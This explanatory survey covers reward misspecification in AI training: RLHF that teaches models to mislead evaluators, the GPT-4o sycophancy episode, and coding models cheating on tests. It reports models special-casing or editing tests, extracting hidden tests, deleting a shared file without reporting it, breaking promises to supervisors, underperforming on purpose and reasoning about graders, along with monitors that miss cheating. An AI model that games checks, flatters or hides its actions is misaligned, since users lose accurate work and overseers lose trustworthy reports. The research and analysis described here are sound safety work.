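A perfect reward model would still only predict what people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model right more often or just more convincing. They used tasks with known answers so they could check whether people's judgments were correct.

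In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with experience in the language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

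Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators checked programs in much the same way.

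| | Questions, reward from similar arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. In the first column, evaluators who read the trained model's arguments did worse than chance.

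Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. An argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, with more plausible invented evidence and subtler logical errors. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore had to rely on their own quick tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The program the model produced for the same problem before training was cleanly written and passed 58 per cent, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

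The fault lay in the reward, not in the training procedure. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Laziness does not explain the result either, since the evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's work.

The study has limits. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time to judge hard material. Even before the training, they were wrong on about 40% of the questions. People with more time would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers, but the people whose votes train chatbots often spend only a minute or so on a comparison.

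### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version praised users extravagantly and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two accounts of what had happened. They are still among the most detailed descriptions any company has given of a reward going wrong in a product.

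OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the next day. It attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and how it drew on recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

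The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' unease, and released the model.

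The A/B test could hardly have settled the question, because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal the update had used in training. If flattery gets more thumbs-up, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test. The testers' judgment was the only check that did not depend on users' approval or a benchmark.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, after seeing how the model behaved in use, OpenAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

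OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over such problems even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which resembles YouTube's move from clicks to watch time. Satisfaction after a month is probably closer to what people need from a chatbot than a click after one answer, but it can still reward sycophancy, because a person can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never disagrees.

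Both accounts come from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up signal is a likely cause, but nobody outside the company has the data to confirm it.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The simplest explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. An earlier study, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises, found that both human annotators and models trained on their choices frequently preferred a sycophantic answer to a truthful correction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined this more closely at Meta. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right is no fault, so they count only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. They had a language model grade the answers in three large collections of human comparisons. (In a check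 on 299 examples, its verdict matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time.)

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

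People leaned slightly towards agreeable answers, often when the user was right. More worryingly, though, when a user made an unjustified claim about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Participants in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because someone voting for a favourite chatbot judges differently from someone whom researchers have asked to think about values.

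A slight preference for agreement in the data can still become a strong habit in the chatbot, because training keeps reinforcing agreement for as long as it earns extra reward. If users are right in most of the comparisons, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general, even though every rater had a sound reason for choosing the agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a chatbot on the human comparisons.

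Two other causes of inappropriate agreement have been measured. Training on a language model's grades of answers raised it by 3 percentage points when the written grading criteria stressed values such as empathy, compared with criteria that played those values down. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised it by 7 points on average across 14 models. The profile does not affect the model's training, so even a perfect reward model would not have removed this increase.

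### How often chatbots give way

Chatbots also drop correct answers when users object. In research that *Sweet Talkers* cites, asking models "Are you sure?" made them change their answer 46 per cent of the time and cut their performance by 17 per cent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions found sycophancy in 58 per cent of cases, but models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15 per cent. The larger figure is a poor measure of harm because it includes cases where the chatbot accepted a valid correction. SycEval, a benchmark described in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), counts changes towards right and wrong answers separately.

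Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how sycophantic a chatbot was and how much people liked it. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy before agreement but was meant to stay polite, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent.

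About 200 people then discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions, and another 198 got feedback from one on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

If these ratings were the reward, they would push a chatbot away from accuracy, but only as far as the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark. Stronger flattery would earn no extra reward. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could easily have gone undetected, and training can exploit differences that small.

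### What flattery does to users

Experiments on whether sycophantic chatbots cause harm have had mixed results. In studies that *A Rational Analysis* reviews, people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. After discussing a personal conflict, they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. *SWAY* (2026) cites work in which such chatbots made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

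Naveed and Fain found less of an effect. The version of the chatbot made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of their finished emails. People who talked with the objective version were more likely to lose some confidence in their views, which may not be bad on a contested question. The tasks may explain part of the difference in results. A customer who wants a refund for the wrong headphones needs help with the email and probably doesn't need her view of herself challenged, but someone who has fallen out with his brother might need that challenge.

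### Which fixes worked

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and they work to some extent. They raised the accuracy of Naveed and Fain's chatbot under pressure by 22 percentage points without retraining, and OpenAI used them to limit the effects of the GPT-4o update overnight. But users liked the more accurate chatbot less, so a developer who added such instructions and then kept training the chatbot on users' ratings would probably undo part of the improvement.

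Changing the reward is a more fundamental fix. The best result is still from Wen and colleagues, whose model became more accurate and less misleading when they rewarded true correctness. That requires an answer key, which most conversations lack, and this is largely why developers turned to human approval.

Developers who must still use human approval as a reward can choose more carefully whose approval to use and on which questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from a wider population and rebalancing the comparisons so that agreeing with a user who needs correcting does not earn extra reward. The small margin in Community Alignment makes this plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a chatbot trained on such data flatters less.

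Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites documentation of a training reward aimed at sycophancy and a paper reporting that simple artificial training examples reduce it. Such a penalty depends on the grader's accuracy. A grader that treated all agreement as flattery would train the chatbot to contradict people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by having the grader judge the user's claim before it judges the answer, which is feasible when a user gets the boiling point of water wrong but much harder when a user describes her marriage and asks whether she was right to leave.

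## Passing tests as a reward for coding models

Programmers wrote automatic tests to catch mistakes long before anyone used tests to train AI. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A good set of tests gives AI developers something close to an answer key, which most conversations lack. Coding models have improved very quickly at passing tests. But software maintainers would reject much of the code that passes, and some models pass by cheating.

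### From tests to reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. With code, one round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem, such as a bug report and the files of the faulty program.
2. It writes several solutions, each in a fresh copy of the program.
3. A computer runs the same tests on every copy.
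4. A solution that passes all the tests earns a reward of 1, and any other solution earns 0.
5. The training program makes the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely, with the same arithmetic as for a maths problem.

Coding meets most of Wei's conditions. Programmers rarely argue about whether a function returned the right number. Many tests finish in seconds, a company can run thousands of them at once, and the share of tests passed can rank partial solutions. Public code archives also contain a huge number of old bugs, each with its fix and tests to confirm the fix, so developers don't have to invent every problem.

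Passing tests is a doubtful measure of code's real quality, because a test covers only the inputs its writer thought of, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover every input.

### Rising scores on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests that 12 open-source projects had already resolved. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, which is what the project's maintainers would have seen at the time. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and must keep passing, to check that the fix didn't break anything else.

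Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025 the best models solved between 40 and 52 per cent of these, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 80.9 per cent by February 2026. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

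The principle predicts gains this fast on a task that is easy to score automatically. The gains don't show how much of the improvement came from training on tests, because developers changed many other things about their models in the same period. They also don't show how many of the bugs the models really fixed.

### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the problems. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

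- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the problem never mentioned. One set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer had happened to choose that name, and a solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One original fix had dealt with three separate bugs, but the benchmark described only one of them. Models often fixed the bug they were told about and failed the tests for the other two.
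- The remaining 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. Epoch AI had put the error rate at between 5 and 10 per cent, partly because maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. But their acceptance shows only that one solution was good, not that the tests would accept a different good solution. People who write tests for their own fix have little reason to allow for others.

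If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, barely above the record at the time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting appeared in a later version of the software. The projects are public, so their later history can easily end up in a model's training data.

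To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, using up to 15 turns to elicit details they could only have known from training. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to do so. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the score and told other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro.

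OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the public set). Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, found 249 (34.1 per cent). Besides narrow and wide tests, the problems included misleading instructions and tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

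The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3 per cent, means the model passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It passed some of these because their tests check too little. In other cases, it may have guessed the unstated requirement or memorised it. OpenAI found some evidence of memorised answers in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified.

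Narrow and wide tests make models look worse than they are, while thin tests and memorised answers make them look better. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, and it probably differs from model to model. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was bound to find more narrow and wide tests than thin ones, because it covered only problems that a model often failed, which excludes problems whose tests are too easy to pass.

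### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

METR looked for the opposite error, poor code that passes the tests. When someone proposes a change to an open-source project, a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the project. For most purposes, mergeable code is the target, and passing the tests is a proxy for it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of runs (plus or minus 19 points, because the sample was small). METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

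Four of the 15 solutions passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task took by hand. So the model had done useful work, though less than a "pass" suggests. Solutions that failed the tests had formatting and documentation faults at about the same rate. The sample is very small, but this is what one would expect, since the tests did not check documentation.

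METR's staff had not written or maintained the code they were judging. For a larger comparison in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to 95 of the benchmark's problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent. Maintainers evidently disagree, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose code they accepted 34 per cent of the time gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

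On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their solutions than when the automatic tests did. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported bug.

The tests rarely rejected code that the maintainers would have accepted. The maintainers also reviewed rejected solutions to 27 problems and found an acceptable solution to only one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct code, probably because the two groups applied different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject working code, while the maintainers asked whether they would merge the particular code they were reviewing, which is a higher standard. OpenAI also looked only at the problems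 that were hardest for a strong model.

METR warns against reading its result as a limit on what models can do. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer gets comments from the reviewer and tries again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, improved on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, mainly in code quality, which SWE-bench doesn't score. So developers can improve qualities that the tests leave out. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when it left out models that had not been the best of their time.

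### A function that passes three tests out of four

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the median, the middle value of a list of numbers. If the list has an even number of entries, the median is halfway between the two in the middle. The model can see three tests, and a fourth is hidden. Here are the results of three possible programs:

| Input | Right answer | Program A | Program B | Program C |
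|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (hidden) | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |

Program A sorts the list and takes the entry just past halfway, which is wrong for lists of even length. Program B returns a stored answer for each of the three visible inputs and 0 for anything else, without computing a median. Program C is correct.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, writing each of these programs twice and two others that crash. If only the visible tests count, six attempts pass and the average reward is 0.75. Training then makes all six more likely, with a weight of 0.25 each, so it reinforces the stored answers as much as the correct method. If the hidden test also counts, only the two copies of C pass. They get a weight of 0.75 each, and the other six attempts get −0.25 each.

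Both bad programs fail the hidden test, but the score doesn't distinguish A's honest mistake from B's trick. Partial credit would be worse, because B would still earn three-quarters of the marks.

A faulty test does more damage. Suppose the test's author wrongly expects the median of 9, 7 and 8 to be 7. Of eight attempts, seven calculate the median correctly and fail, while one returns the stored answers and passes. The average reward is 0.125, so training makes the trick more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and makes every correct program less likely. OpenAI's audits covered benchmarks, and companies don't publish the error rates of their training problems. But if those problems also come from old bug fixes, some of them will probably reward only attempts that cheat.

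### Ways of cheating on tests

Program B is an example of special-casing, one of four tricks that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) observed in leading models in *ImpossibleBench*. A model may also edit the tests so that they expect whatever its code produces. It may redefine "equal" so that its output matches any answer. Or its code may count how often the tests have called it and give a different answer each time. METR had reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tampered with a timing function to fool the program that scored its work.

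Zhong and colleagues wanted a measure of cheating that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. They took problems from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. No correct program can pass such a test. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test looked wrong, so any model that passed must have broken the rules.

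When one test per problem was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered SWE-bench problems but only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained programming puzzles. More capable models tended to cheat more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four tricks.

These figures don't estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary work, because the problems left no honest way to pass. On the puzzles, the models could also submit up to ten times and got a report of the failed tests after each submission. A programmer whose tests are correct would see much less cheating.

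### One model, three scores

In June 2026, cheating made it nearly impossible to tell how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, expressed as the working time a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

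| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR can measure reliably |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same set of tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may be too harsh, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the cheating out removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which was already limited. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

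METR considered none of the three values reliable. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend instead, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

### How much models differ

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It reports the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that the test repeats each variant five times. The table combines a figure from the tracker with others from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

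| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot that anyone can download were among the worst.

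The tracker counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary along the way. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Because the tracker includes cases like this, which involve no test suite, a low rate on it doesn't guarantee a low rate on ImpossibleBench.

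Small differences at the top of the table may not mean much. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, though not for a gap of 50 points.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation in cheating rates comes from the tests. Within ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's rate was 2.9 per cent on puzzles and 76 per cent on problems from real software projects. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It makes little sense to compare those numbers with Gray Swan's, because each group defines cheating differently and gives the agents different opportunities to cheat.

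Gray Swan ran all its models on the same scenarios, so the scenarios don't explain the differences between models. Ability might, because a weak model may never find a trick for training to reinforce. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, describes deliberate attempts to make freely available models cheat by training them on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Under many variations of the training, the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

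Ability can't explain Gray Swan's ranking, though, since some of the most capable models cheated least. The differences more likely come from how many faulty tasks developers removed from training and whether they penalised the tricks they found. The two Google models' cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly eight, which suggests that these measures can vary a great deal between models from one company. But the developers have not published enough about their training for outsiders to check. A low rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognise a test or to hide its tricks. METR raised that concern about future models after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how it was being evaluated.

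### What reduces cheating

Zhong and colleagues measured several remedies on their impossible problems, where a perfect score is zero.

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short puzzles | GPT-5: from over 85% to 1%; o3: from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones, SWE-bench problems | GPT-5: from 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: from 55% to 50% |
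| Letting the model stop and ask for a person, SWE-bench problems | GPT-5: from 54% to 9%; o3: from 49% to 12% |
| Hiding the tests, SWE-bench problems | Close to zero |

Under the loose instructions, the model had to pass all the tests, while under the clearer, strict instructions it had to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On the original puzzles, which had correct tests, the choice of instructions did not significantly affect how many the models solved. But the strict instructions had a much smaller effect on the larger, more realistic problems, which matter to most programmers.

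Giving the models a set phrase for handing the problem to a person worked better there. GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating, with a fairly small loss in ordinary performance, but the phrase helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating apparently happened because the set-up kept prompting the models to try again and gave them no way to end the task by saying it couldn't be done.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating the most, but the models then solved fewer ordinary problems because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on ordinary problems and stopped the test editing that made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's cheating, but it didn't stop special-casing. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving the model some tests to work with and reserving others for the grader, as in the median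 example.

Hidden tests work only as long as they stay hidden from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about METR's hidden tests, and GPT-5.2 had memorized what one of SWE-bench's tests required. The grader therefore needs to run where the model can't access it, and the problems need to be new to the model, which is why Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private.

Using another model to watch for cheating is less dependable. In the same study, monitors built on Anthropic's models caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench problems. In one case, a model kept an outdated setting to pass the altered test, and the monitor accepted the explanation that this was for "backward compatibility", which would be a good reason in other circumstances.

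These experiments all tested finished models under changed conditions, and none retrained a model. If the tests used in training still reward special-casing, training makes it more likely, even when the model is instructed not to cheat. A developer therefore has to fix the tests as well as the instruction.

Perfectly secure tests also wouldn't close the gap that METR found between passing code and mergeable code, because the cases it counted in 2025 didn't involve cheating. To close that gap, the grader must also judge documentation and readability. METR suggests that language models might do this, but leaves open whether their judgements are good enough to train on. The alternative is to have experienced programmers read the code, but a maintainer can't review thousands of attempts a minute.

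## What models learn about the grader

A coding model that learns to exploit one faulty test may have learned only that trick. Or it may have learned to look for other tricks, or to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, regardless of what the user asked for. Some researchers think learning to cheat can also make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to tests.

There is fairly direct evidence that models trained to cheat in some ways also learn to cheat in others. EleutherAI built a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, trained models on some of the exploits and tested them on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated more on exploits they had never seen, whether or not they were asked to. Qwen models cheated more only when the researchers explicitly asked them to, so they seem to have learned how to cheat without becoming much more inclined to do it.

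### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is a behaviour, while reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader prefers. ("Belief" here means information that the model acts on as if it were true.) A model can do either without the other. One that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" is reward hacking, but it may have no information about graders. A reward-seeker that expects honest work to score best will work honestly.

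Ordinary training doesn't easily separate a model that seeks reward from one that does what its user wants. Suppose 90 of 100 training problems have sound tests and 10 have faulty ones. A model that follows the user's wishes passes 90, while one that works out how to pass each test passes all 100, so training favours the second. If the developer repairs the 10 faulty tests, both models pass all 100 and earn the same reward. Training then no longer favours reward-seeking, but it doesn't remove any that the model has already learned.

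To separate the two, researchers need a case where the model expects the grader to reward something other than what the user wants. They can state this difference in the prompt, but capable models often recognise this as a test. In one example, a model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so it looked loyal to the user while still seeking reward.

### Changing what a model believes

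Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They taught models false information by training them on invented news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what a grader or another party wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it, because the models might have copied such an example if they had seen one.

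In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. (The programming language Python treats them the same.) A second copy of the model got documents that said the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

gap = rate of single quotes in the first copy − rate of single quotes in the second copy.

If the first copy uses single quotes in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap of about zero.

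The documents include a second party because an earlier version without one failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. When the documents give the two parties opposing preferences, the model can't assume that they agree.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the gaps identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader, which they think happened because they had trained it too weakly. Even so, a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence than the size of any one gap, since flaws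 in the documents should affect both versions alike.

### What happened during o3's training

The team then tested four checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run that was part of making OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

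Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

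| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint would look more honest than the other one. An honesty test that the model recognised as a test could therefore overestimate its honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify records, showed the same pattern.

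However, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early checkpoint break its promise less often, probably because they contained so much about honesty. The late checkpoint had been breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's blog post, gives a simpler example. A prompt asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but also includes metadata, apparently by accident, indicating that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The team picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such answers were. In the team's tests of this general kind, the early and late checkpoints both chose their final action to satisfy the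 grader in about 40 per cent of runs. The tendency was evidently well established by the early checkpoint, and its growth between checkpoints appeared only when the team changed the models' beliefs.

The same method suggests that training on a flawed score can teach a model more than how to exploit that score. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two openly available models on coding tasks they could pass by editing the test files. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on one choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so learning to do so had made both models more responsive to graders' preferences on an unrelated matter, though Kimi only a little.

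### The released version of o3

The checkpoints were not products. They all came from one training run, had no safety training, and faced mostly short tasks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, compares the late checkpoint with the released o3, which went through further training. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model when the scenario doesn't mention it. The researchers found metagaming by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer.

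Metagaming had increased during o3's reinforcement learning, even on tasks where the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. On tests of honesty and similar behaviour, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. What happened between the late checkpoint and the released model depended on the test:

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misconduct |
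|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Later training nearly eliminated the falsified records, but deliberate underperformance became more common. The analysis does not establish whether the drop in falsified records means that o3 had better motives or had merely stopped writing about oversight.

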